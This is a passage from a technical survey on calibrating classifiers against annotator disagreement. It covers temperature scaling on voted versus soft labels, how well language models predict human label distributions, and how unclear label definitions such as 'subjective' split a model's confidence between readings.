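Tao and colleagues demonstrate the problem with voted labels on artificial data, which consist of points in three clusters with one label for each cluster. Annotators agree about the two outer clusters, but in the middle one, 70% choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the voted label there is always label 1. They trained a small neural network on the voted labels and then fitted a temperature using additional voted labels. ECE against the voted labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against the annotator distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

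Log loss explains the change. For a point in the middle cluster, the loss against the voted label is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of label 1, and it falls until *p* reaches 1. If all the remaining probability is on label 2, the loss against the annotators is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. Fitting to the voted labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.97 when there is only one alternative. If the clusters are equally large, a confidence near 1 in the middle one adds about 0.30/3, or 10 percentage points, to the error against the annotators, close to the observed 9.64%. Platt scaling had almost the same effect, with errors of 0.68% and 9.70%.

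Two propositions describe when this happens. The first concerns disputed items where the model's confidence in the voted label is already higher than the share of annotators who chose it. On these items, fitting to voted labels gives a lower temperature than fitting to the annotator distribution, which leaves the model too confident. The lower temperature can still be above 1, as it was for a classifier of small photographs, where voted labels gave 2.03 and the annotator distribution gave 3.18.

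According to the second proposition, the average gap between confidence and the annotators' share never shrinks as disagreement grows, if the temperature was fitted to voted labels. This assumes that the model is about equally confident on disputed and undisputed items, and that the largest share of votes falls as disagreement rises. The result may not hold for a model whose confidence drops on disputed items. It did hold for the models that Tao and colleagues tested, and on ChaosNLI their gap was between 19 and 25 percentage points.

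The ChaosNLI test used 3,113 items, half for fitting and half for testing, and two models trained for the task. The figures are ECE against the annotator distribution, in percent:

| Correction | Labels used for fitting | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| Temperature | Voted | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Dirichlet | Voted | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| Temperature | Voted, softened | 4.2 | 2.7 |
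| Temperature | One random annotation per item | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Temperature | Full annotator distribution | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Dirichlet | Full annotator distribution | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Fitting to voted labels helped here, unlike in the artificial example, because both models started out extremely overconfident. Fitting to annotations helped much more. With voted labels, the flexible Dirichlet method did slightly worse than a single temperature, so the remaining error came mainly from the choice of labels rather than the simplicity of the correction.

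One annotation per item was enough to fit a single temperature, because over many items that divide annotators 70 to 30, about 30% of randomly drawn labels will be the minority label. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the result was within 0.6 percentage points of the result from fitting to the full distribution of labels. A researcher with a budget for 500 labels could therefore label 500 items once instead of 100 items five times. A different randomly chosen person has to label each item, or the temperature will fit one annotator's habits.

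Softening the voted labels requires no extra annotation. If a model gives the voted label an average probability of 0.8, the method uses the remaining 0.2 as an estimate of disagreement and spreads it evenly over all labels. This worked well on ChaosNLI, but for one classifier of skin images it reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The method relies on the model's average doubt being similar to the annotators' average disagreement.

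However, one label per item can't show which items people disagree on. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on annotator distributions for the same kind of sentence pairs. The models' distance from the annotators improved little beyond about 10 annotators per item, but the match between the ranking of items by model uncertainty and the ranking by human disagreement kept improving until there were 20 to 50.

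Ratings can reduce the number of annotations needed for item-level tests. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, used two or three ratings of how likely the second sentence is to be true, instead of 100 votes. They converted each model's soft label to the same scale by counting "correct" as 1, "neither" as 0.2 and "incorrect" as 0. Five models ranked in the same order as they did with the 100 votes. The conversion loses information, since a unanimous "neither" and a split of 20% "correct" and 80% "incorrect" both become 0.2. It also requires labels that fit on a scale.

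### Do language models reproduce the disagreement?

All these corrections adjust a model's probabilities after the model produces them. A language model might also predict the distribution of annotators' labels directly, either through its token probabilities or by stating the distribution when prompted.

Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged hate speech in tweets about Brexit, offensive language in tweets about American politics and Covid-19, and abuse in conversations with chatbots. The prompts asked for one label, a list of labels from imagined annotators, or a soft label. Some also told the model to consider the perspectives of different groups, and some included examples.

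When asked for soft labels, the models tended to repeat a few patterns such as 0.9/0.1 and 0.8/0.2. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, had seen the same repetition in an earlier GPT model. When the models listed labels from imagined annotators, they often gave every annotator the same label. Adding examples to the prompt often failed to help, even when the researchers chose texts on which annotators had disagreed.

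Asking for a single label and reading the probabilities behind it worked better. Muscato and colleagues measured the results by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. On that scale, a 90/10 split is 0.09 away from a 60/40 split. On the Brexit tweets, telling DeepSeek-7b-chat to consider several perspectives lowered the divergence from 0.36 to 0.19 without changing its accuracy.

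These averages can still hide failures on disputed texts. All annotators agreed on 69% of the Brexit tweets and 86% of the chatbot conversations. A fixed answer of 0.9/0.1 is only 0.05 away from a unanimous vote for the same label, so it can score well on such data without identifying any disagreement.

A larger test included newer commercial models and oversampled disputed texts. For *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 640,000 answers from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Half of the answers concerned 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people each had labelled, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Each model labelled every comment 40 times in total, across four temperature settings. The researchers used the share of a model's answers for each emotion as the model's soft label for that comment.

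The four language models' average divergence from the annotators ranged from 0.45 for Qwen to 0.59 for Claude, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa model trained on comments from the same collection. The correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the human labels was between 0.20 and 0.24 for the language models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. Qwen's divergence was lower because it gave cautious answers, often "neutral", and so avoided large errors, not because it was better at recognizing disagreement.

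The results depended heavily on the emotion. For gratitude, which people usually express with words such as "thanks", the correlation between the models' and the annotators' label shares reached 0.76. For realization, which readers have to infer from context, it was at most 0.18. Isotonic regression, fitted to human labels, reduced the divergence by 12 to 14% for three of the models but increased it for Qwen.

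The small number of annotators must explain some of the weak correlation with human entropy. If a comment would divide the whole population 70 to 30, three annotators will still agree unanimously 37% of the time, and the data will show no disagreement. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) trained classifiers on the annotator distributions, but their correlations were still only 0.29 to 0.375. Still, RoBERTa's 0.47 shows that the Reddit data contained more information about disagreement than the language models picked up. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), their uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.55, with about 50 annotators per image in one of the two datasets.

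Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models directly what share of people would choose each label, which neither of the other language model studies did. They tested 60 combinations of model and prompt, using models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, on tasks covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Each prompt contained the original annotation guidelines and told the model to consider possible disagreement.

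Asking a model to state what share of people would choose a label gave a better forecast than sampling ten answers in more than 90% of comparisons. Part of this advantage comes from the design. The sampling prompts asked for the most likely human label, so a model that correctly estimated a 60 to 40 split should have given the majority label every time. The temperature was also 0.6 or 0.7, which makes the samples more alike. The comparison gives a reason not to treat agreement among such samples as agreement among people, but it doesn't show that sampling is worse in general.

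On randomly chosen texts, the language models had some success at predicting how much people disagreed. For hate speech, their best correlation with actual disagreement was 0.46, compared with 0.55 for a small model trained on thousands of human labels. For chatbot preferences, the best language model reached 0.23 and the trained models were close to zero.

The models' forecasts were less accurate on texts that strongly divided annotators. Ni and colleagues selected 200 texts per dataset on which at least a third of the annotators had voted against the majority. Without examples in the prompt, the forecasts were off by 19 to 29 percentage points on average, depending on the task and the type of reasoning. A constant forecast of 50% would have been off by at most 17 points on every text, though the models could not have known that the texts were selected this way. Models trained to reason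 on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons on these texts. Writing out some reasoning helped the chat models, so the training is a more likely cause of the reasoning models' weaker results than the reasoning itself.

Other evidence points to a partial resemblance. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions could choose "unknown" or "hard to say", and they were less certain on questions that divided the three human annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between models and a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided other coders. That result concerns the labels rather than the models' confidence, and a model can fail on the same texts as people do while still being sure of its answer.

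Ni and colleagues treat calibration and the prediction of disagreement as separate abilities, so a researcher who needs both has to test for both.

### Three reasons for a 70/30 split

An annotator distribution shows how many people disagree, but not why. Suppose annotators label comments as offensive or not, and three comments each split them 70 to 30.

The first comment is a joke about religion. Everyone understands the joke and the rules, but people disagree about how much mockery believers should accept. The second is "Nice work, genius", which could be praise or sarcasm, and the message it replies to might show which. The third quotes an insult to condemn it, and the rules don't cover quotations. The disagreements come from different values, an ambiguous text and different readings of the rules, respectively.

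If people's values differ, the differences should show up consistently across the texts each person rates. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, looked for such patterns in 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, covering offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and two other qualities. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Giving the model the annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it an identification number for each annotator, which let it learn individual habits, helped much more and also improved its predictions of disagreement. Neither kind of information helped with annotators absent from the training data.

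Some disagreement therefore comes from stable differences between individuals, but these need not be differences in values. An annotator may, for example, always count quoted insults as offensive out of habit. Individual differences can also overlap with ambiguity in the task. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studied how people name the unstated connection between two pieces of text, which is often ambiguous. Models trained on individual annotators' labels still predicted those labels best, although one model design learned no individual perspectives.

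If annotators disagree because their values differ, the distribution of labels depends on who the annotators are. Baan and colleagues warn that one set of votes may combine several groups and represent none of them. For example, a 70/30 split could come from two groups that are each unanimous, in which case a model that matches the overall split would give the wrong distribution for each group.

The wording and layout of the task also affect the distribution of labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared labels for the same tweets across several versions of a task about offensive language and hate speech. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share for language models by 2.7 points. A soft label may therefore match the annotators under one design but not another.

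Models may be especially poor at predicting when annotators will read the rules differently. Ni and colleagues examined 40 texts on which a reasoning model and a chat model made different forecasts. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. Such a model would tend to miss the split over the quoted insult. A better forecaster might give "offensive" exactly 0.7, but that forecast would no longer be correct once the researcher added a rule about quotations.

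## How an unclear definition can produce low confidence

A missing rule about quotations can lower a single model's confidence, just as it can cause annotators to disagree. If the prompt doesn't specify whether a quoted opinion counts, the definition has more than one reading, or specific way of applying it. The model's label probability may then combine the answers that the different readings would give.

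### A mixture of readings

Suppose a prompt contains only an instruction to label a sentence as subjective or objective, and the sentence is "The minister, who has long opposed the plan, called it reckless." The sentence is subjective if any reported opinion counts, but probably objective if only the writer's opinion counts, because the writer just reports what the minister thinks.

Researchers have used both readings. In *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language*, Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie (2004) wanted to help analysts search the world's press for opinions, so they marked every opinion and recorded whose it was. For the sentence "'The report is full of absurdities,' Xirao-Nima said", they marked the writer's statement as objective and the speaker's evaluation as subjective. In *On the Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection*,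 Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues (2023) wanted to find sentences that a fact-checker could verify directly, and counted only the opinions of an article's author. They labelled a quotation that begins "Crosbie is an extremely violent man" as objective. Each reading suits its purpose, but a prompt that gives only the two label names leaves that purpose out.

One can describe the model's label probability as a sum over readings *r*. Each term is the weight that the model gives to a reading, multiplied by the label's probability under that reading:

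$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid \text{text}) \, P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}, r)$$

Suppose, for example, that the model would give "subjective" a probability of 0.95 if any reported opinion counts and 0.10 if only the writer's counts. With equal weights on the two rules, the probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525. This is close to even, although the model's confidence in its answer would be fairly high under either rule.

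With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.185. The model now answers "objective" with a confidence of 0.815 because it gives most of the weight to one reading, even though the definition is as unclear as before. In this example, confidence falls below 0.7 only if the weight of the first reading is between about 0.24 and 0.71.

For confidence to fall, the readings must also give the text different labels. "The plan is a disgrace" expresses the writer's own opinion, so it is subjective under both rules, and the model can't be unsure about it however it weights them. A gap in the definition should therefore lower confidence on a recognisable kind of text, in this case sentences with reported opinions, but not on most other texts.

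*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum for questions with several meanings. The paper points out that language models don't normally work out an explicit meaning before answering, which makes it hard to separate doubt about the question from doubt about the answer. The weights therefore describe a model's behaviour, and nobody can observe them directly. The description is more literal for a model that reasons before it answers, since it may count only the writer's view in one reasoning trace and only the minister's in another. The mixture then appears only across repeated runs.

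A researcher can test whether the model's original probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two readings by adding the rule for each reading to the prompt in turn. If the rules give 0.95 and 0.10 and the original prompt gives 0.40, the implied weight of the first reading is (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.35. If the original prompt gives 0.98, no weighted average can produce it, because it is higher than both probabilities. The researcher may have missed a third reading, or the added text may have affected the probability in some way other than by specifying the reading.

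### Uncertainty between readings and within them

Entropy, the measure of how evenly probability spreads over the labels, can be divided into a part that comes from the choice of reading and a part that would remain after the choice:

$$\underbrace{H(\text{label})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(\text{label}; r)}_{\text{between readings}} + \underbrace{\sum_r P(r)\, H(\text{label} \mid r)}_{\text{within readings}}$$

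The between-readings part is the mutual information between the label and the reading, which is how much learning which reading applies would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It equals the total entropy minus the average entropy within readings. For the minister sentence with equal weights, the probability of 0.525 gives a total entropy of 0.998 bits. The entropies within the two readings are 0.286 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.378. The difference is 0.62 bits, so most of the uncertainty comes from the definition.

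The table compares this case with three others, also using illustrative probabilities. The sentence "The plan is radical" is in the writer's own words, so its label is the same under both readings, but "radical" may be a criticism or a plain description.

| Sentence | Weights | P(subjective) under each reading | P(subjective) overall | Total (bits) | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
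| The minister called it reckless | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.525 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| The minister called it reckless | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| The plan is radical | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.525, 0.525 | 0.525 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The plan is a disgrace | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The first and third rows have the same soft label, but a rule about quotations would help only with the first. In the second row, the between-readings part falls to 0.24 bits because the model gives one reading little weight. A researcher can measure how much the definition matters, independently of the model's own weights, by supplying both readings and weighting them equally. The between-readings part for the minister sentence is then 0.62 bits.

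### Estimating the parts with clarifications

When nobody has listed the possible readings, a language model can try to generate them. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. A model writes several clarifications of an unclear input. For "Who is the president of this country?", a clarification might be "'This country' refers to the US." The same model or a second one then answers the input with each clarification attached, and the formula above splits the entropy of the pooled answers. The method can clarify only the instruction, which is the relevant case for a label definition.

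Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on a set of clear and ambiguous instructions, each paired with about 15 questions that were clear in themselves. The between-readings part averaged 0.75 for ambiguous instructions and 0.10 for clear ones. It detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.81, meaning an 81% chance that an ambiguous case scores higher than a clear one. The AUROC was 0.66 for the total entropy of the answers to the original prompt and 0.58 for asking the model whether the input was ambiguous. These instructions were easy cases because the researchers deliberately made the ambiguities explicit. On AmbigQA, a collection of real questions with subtler ambiguities, the between-readings part had an AUROC of 0.72.

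Much of the remaining error comes from readings that the generated clarifications missed. When Hou and colleagues used the clarifications supplied in the datasets instead, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for instructions and 0.90 for AmbigQA. This is a reason to have someone who knows the subject write, or at least check, the list of readings for a labelling task.

The sampling temperature also affects the split. Hou and colleagues estimated probabilities from ten answers at a temperature of 0.5. For the minister sentence with equal weights, that temperature would change the probabilities from 0.95 and 0.10 to about 0.997 and 0.012. The between-readings part would rise from 0.62 to 0.94 bits, and the within-readings part would fall almost to zero. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this distortion.

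### The dispute over names and answers

The names for the two parts are confusing because they depend on what varies. In an older method, the researcher trains several models and gives them all the same input. Disagreement between the models counts as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that better modelling can reduce, and the average uncertainty within each model counts as aleatoric, or inherent in the data. Hou and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the input, so the names swap. Disagreement between clarifications becomes the aleatoric part, and the uncertainty that remains within each one is roughly epistemic. Calling the remainder epistemic is accurate only if the unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. "The plan is radical" doesn't meet this condition, because its uncertainty remains within each reading and a better model might not remove it.

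Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object to using answers to detect ambiguity. They argue that answers add nothing when every interpretation leads to its own definite answer, because the answers then vary exactly as the interpretations do. In other cases, answers can mislead. A model may give the same answer under different interpretations because it lacks the knowledge to tell them apart, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers under two clarifications that mean the same thing, which suggests ambiguity where there is none.

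Both errors can occur with label definitions. A weak model might ignore a rule about quotations and give "subjective" a probability of 0.95 with or without the rule, so the between-readings part would be zero. Or it might give "subjective" 0.10 when told to "count only the writer's opinions" and 0.30 when told to "ignore the opinions of other people". The two instructions mean the same thing for the minister sentence, but the difference in probability would add about 0.05 bits to the between-readings part if they were weighted equally.

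Nahum and colleagues instead group clarifications that mean the same thing and compute the entropy of the groups, without asking for answers. On three sets of ambiguous and clear questions, tested with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gave an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers. They also showed that the answer-based estimate depends on which model answers. With the clarifications held fixed, switching from a larger to a smaller Claude model lowered the AUROC on AmbigQA by 4.2 percentage points, although the questions were no less ambiguous.

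The advantage may not carry over to labelling. It was largest for questions that models had to translate into database queries, where one interpretation allows many correct queries. On AmbigQA, where answers are short, the two approaches performed almost equally well, and labels are shorter still. The entropy of the readings also shows only that the definition has a gap, not which labels the gap affects. With two equally weighted readings of "subjective", it is 1 bit for every text in the collection, including "The plan is a disgrace". The answer-based part is zero for that sentence and 0.62 bits for the minister sentence, so it identifies the texts where the gap matters. Nahum and colleagues accept that a low answer-based estimate can be correct when only the immediate answer matters. For labelling, it therefore seems clearer to drop the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and report the parts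 between and within readings.

### Clarifications that settle the question too early

Both approaches rely on the generated clarifications covering the possible interpretations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that they may not, because a model has to interpret an input to rewrite it, and it usually chooses one interpretation when the input is ambiguous. The rewritten versions then share that interpretation, so the ambiguity is gone before anyone measures it.

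Suppose a researcher asks a model to clarify the instruction "Label the sentence subjective or objective" and gets five versions, all of which say in different words that a subjective sentence expresses its writer's opinion. The answers will agree, and the between-readings part for the minister sentence will be close to zero, just as it would be for a clear definition. This objection applies most strongly to paraphrases, since a model prompted for clarifications is at least asked for alternatives. Even then, it can leave out a reading that it would never choose itself.

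Their alternative is to make small edits that require no understanding of the input. A program replaces a word with a common synonym, expands "who's" to "who is", or adds a phrase such as "According to the passage" at the start. It then pools the answers to the original and edited questions and measures how much they disagree. The idea is that small changes to an ambiguous question push the model towards different interpretations.

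Averaged over four sets of questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64, depending on the model and the version of the method. Simpler methods, such as sampling answers to the original question, had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.59. On AmbigQA, the version that needs no access to the model's internals reached 0.63 with one model but only 0.50 and 0.52 with the other two. These results support the objection more strongly than the remedy. An AUROC of 0.64 is too low to decide whether a particular text or definition is ambiguous, and the edits may miss the same readings that the model's answers miss. Readings written by a person don't depend on the model being able to produce them.

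### What the SUBJ labels record

SUBJ, a standard dataset for subjectivity, shows how much a label's meaning can differ from its name. In *A Sentimental Education*, Pang and Lee (2004) wanted to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and expected that removing plot descriptions first would help. They needed thousands of labelled sentences to train a program to find those descriptions. Instead of paying annotators, they treated 5,000 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes reviews as subjective and 5,000 sentences from Internet Movie Database plot summaries as objective.

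The labels therefore record where a sentence came from. Pang and Lee called the plot sentences "(mostly) objective", since they had not checked each one. In two invented examples, a plot summary that describes "a ruthless but charming thief" would be labelled "objective", and a review snippet that says only that the film follows three sisters through one summer would be labelled "subjective". The labels worked for Pang and Lee's purpose, since removing the sentences labelled "objective" raised the accuracy of one sentiment classifier from 82.8% to 86.4%. But if a model receives only the words "subjective" and "objective", its input doesn't specify that the intended distinction is between reviews and plot summaries.

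Early prompted models did badly on SUBJ. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, had RoBERTa-large fill the gap in "This is ___" after each sentence, with "subjective" and "objective" as the label words. They also tested the film-review sentences of SST-2, with "It was ___" and the label words "great" and "terrible". The accuracies, in percent, were:

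| Method | SUBJ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| Prompt without examples | 51.4 | 83.6 |
| Prompt with 32 examples | 53.6 | 84.8 |
| Training on 16 examples per label | 90.8 | 81.4 |
| Training on the full dataset | 97.0 | 95.0 |

The sentences in SUBJ can't be especially hard, because training on 32 of them raised accuracy to 90.8%. Even a simple word-counting classifier in Pang and Lee's study reached 92% after training on the full dataset. The prompt lacked information about the distinction the labels record. On SST-2, by contrast, the model could already use "great" and "terrible" in roughly the intended way.

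The SUBJ result could also have causes other than an unclear definition. The model may have been biased towards one label word, since always choosing one label would give 50%. Its ability may also be limited. With the same kind of prompt, it scored only 50.8% when deciding whether a sentence answers a question, a task with a much clearer definition, where always choosing the most common label gives 49.5%. The failure of the 32 examples is also little evidence about the definition, because Gao and colleagues suggest that smaller models are too weak to learn from examples in a prompt.

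Even fairly small chat models can now label sentiment in film reviews accurately. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Llama 2 7B Chat labelled 96.4% of SST-2 correctly without any examples. One reason may be that a review snippet nearly always expresses the reviewer's own opinion, so it seldom matters that the definition doesn't specify whose opinion counts. It often matters in news articles, where a single paragraph may quote several people.

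### News sentences and written rules

Ruggeri and colleagues wrote their rules after their annotators disagreed about some sentences. Six people labelled English and Italian news sentences in two rounds, with a discussion of difficult cases. Four kinds of sentence caused trouble: quotations, emotions, intensifiers such as "so damaged", and speculation about what someone hopes to achieve. They counted intensifiers and speculation as signs of subjectivity but labelled "He looked like he was on the verge of crying" as objective, because a fact-checker could neither verify it nor rewrite it in a more objective form. Wiebe and colleagues, by contrast, treat emotions as one of the main things to annotate. A model given only the label names is unlikely to guess the rule Ruggeri and colleagues chose.

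Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.39 in the first round to 0.53 in the second, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The rules may not account for all of the increase, because in the second round the annotators who saw isolated sentences reached 0.53, while those who read them in their original order reached 0.38. Even so, the work produced explicit guidelines that later researchers could put into a prompt. *A Corpus for Sentence-level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023) describes 1,049 sentences, 411 of them subjective, collected with written guidelines.

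*CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a competition report on this task, compared a basic prompt with one based on the annotation guidelines. GPT-4o-mini labelled English news sentences with each prompt, and then with added examples. Precision is the share of the model's "subjective" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of subjective sentences it found. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two labels.

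| Prompt | Macro F1 | Precision for "subjective" | Recall for "subjective" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Based on the guidelines | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Guidelines and 6 random examples | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Guidelines and 12 random examples | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sentences the model labelled subjective relative to the number in the reference labels. This ratio was about 2.1 with the basic prompt, 1.2 with the guidelines and 0.9 with six examples. The researchers suggest that the model overused "subjective" because the basic prompt specified too little. The overuse is consistent with the model counting any reported opinion as subjective, and it resembles GPT-5's high subjectivity ratings for Estonian news stories with quotations. It doesn't prove that quotations were the cause, because a general preference for the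 word "subjective" would have the same effect.

Examples are harder to interpret than rules. They can show which reading applies, but they also give the model information about how common each label is and what the texts look like. Even correct examples can lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 100% accuracy on SST-2 sentences with ordinary examples, but only 56.9% after the researchers replaced all the examples with edited versions whose labels were still correct. A change in accuracy after adding examples is therefore weak evidence about whether the definition was unclear.

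Clarifying one part of a definition can leave another part unclear. Gailit and colleagues instructed GPT-5 that a subjective text need not be emotional and that a lack of emotion should not lower the score. This ruled out one possible reading of "subjective", in which a calm opinion counts as fairly objective, but it did not resolve the gap about quotations.

A longer prompt may also omit what annotators learned outside the written rules. In *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), o3-mini received a full set of 14 decision rules, and one of its explanations cited the absence of evaluative language "by the author", which shows that it applied the intended reading there. Wiebe and colleagues told their annotators that there were no formal criteria for recognising opinions and asked them to use their intuition. New annotators spent about 40 hours in training, comparing their work with agreed answers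 and discussing the differences. Copying their manual into a prompt would give the model only part of the definition the annotators used.

### Low confidence and low accuracy

The results on SUBJ and the news sentences are accuracy figures, which don't show how confident the model was. RoBERTa could have scored 51.4% with low confidence, by giving each label about half of the probability on every sentence, or with high confidence, by giving "subjective" a probability of 99% on every sentence.

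The minister example shows how the two can differ. Suppose there are 100 sentences like it, and the model's probabilities are calibrated under each reading. Of these sentences, 95 are subjective if any reported opinion counts, but 10 are if only the writer's opinion counts.

| Weights of the two readings | Label and confidence | Accuracy if any opinion counts | Accuracy if only the writer's counts |
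|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Subjective, 0.525 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | Objective, 0.815 | 5% | 90% |

In the first row, the model has low confidence in labels that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, depending on the rule behind the reference labels. In the second, it is fairly confident and may be wrong 95% of the time. Filtering out labels with low confidence would remove the first set, even if 95% of its labels are correct, and keep the second.

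The confidence of 0.525 matches neither accuracy, but it would be calibrated against labels from annotators who had the same unclear definition and split evenly between the two readings. If a randomly chosen annotator from this group supplied each reference label, "subjective" would be right (95 + 10)/2 = 52.5% of the time. Low calibration error against such labels could mean that the model reproduces the annotators' confusion about the rule. If the researcher then chose either reading as the rule and had the sentences relabelled, the same probabilities would be off by 42.5 percentage points.

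## How well low confidence tracks unclear definitions in practice

If a model's confidence reflects a mixture of readings of the definition, it should be lower on texts where those readings lead to different labels, and it should rise once the definition specifies which reading applies. The ideal test would compare one model's confidence on the same texts before and after that change. Most of the evidence comes from related measures, such as whether several models agree with one another or whether one model keeps its label when the prompt changes.

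### Texts that divide coders and models

For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three PhD students with training in political science repeated one yes/no labelling task from each of 14 published studies. The tasks included finding negative campaign messages, moral language in party manifestos, and United Nations speeches that treat climate change as a security threat. Each student labelled 100 texts per task, with no practice and no discussion of difficult cases. Thirteen language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. The researchers had compiled these codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5.

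Agreement among the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. In the seven tasks where the coders' alpha was above 0.4, it averaged 0.61, and the alpha between each model and the coders was 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except Mistral 7B. In the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' alpha with the coders was 0.29 to 0.44. These models therefore agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and their agreement was lower in the tasks where the coders agreed less.

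The researchers measured cross-model disagreement on each text as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree and at most 0.5, for an even split. The averages were:

| Tasks | Coders unanimous | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement (alpha above 0.4) | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower agreement (alpha below 0.4) | 0.085 | 0.239 |

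Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on texts that divided the coders as on texts where the coders agreed. It was still modest, since an 11-to-2 split among the models already gives a disagreement score of 0.26. Most of the models must therefore have agreed on many of the texts that divided the coders.

The pattern doesn't seem to come from inexperienced coders. Five specialists with doctorates labelled 20 texts each, with two specialists working on the climate task and three on a task about World Bank loan conditions. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time where the models agreed least, not far above the rate for coin flips. Poor codebooks don't explain it either, since in three further tasks with detailed instructions from earlier research, cross-model disagreement was again higher, by 0.14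 to 0.23, on the texts that divided the three coders.

These comparisons show that people and models have trouble with the same texts, but not whether the texts or the codebook cause the trouble. Testing that requires changing the codebook while keeping the texts the same.

### Rewriting one codebook

The researchers revised the codebook for one task, which was to find discussion of an adversary's domestic politics in US government records from Cold War crises. The new version had clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for texts with mixed content. When the three coders labelled the same 100 texts again, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex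 for them.

Part of the coders' improvement could have come from familiarity, because they were also the study's authors, had developed the new rules and were seeing the texts for the second time. A test with crowd workers avoids this problem. The researchers recruited 165 people online and randomly assigned each of them to one task and one codebook. Ten people labelled 20 of the Cold War texts with the original codebook, and 12 others labelled the same texts with the revised one. Disagreement among the workers, on the same scale as for the models, was 0.42 with the original codebook and 0.29 with the revised one. Their agreement with the three coders was only slightly higher with the revised codebook (66%, compared with 60%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

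Crowd workers' labels were noisier than the models' throughout. On the 20 texts chosen for each task, the workers' average alpha with the coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. The workers still disagreed more on texts where the models disagreed (0.38) than on texts where the models agreed (0.24). Neither education nor knowledge of politics reliably predicted which workers would agree with the coders.

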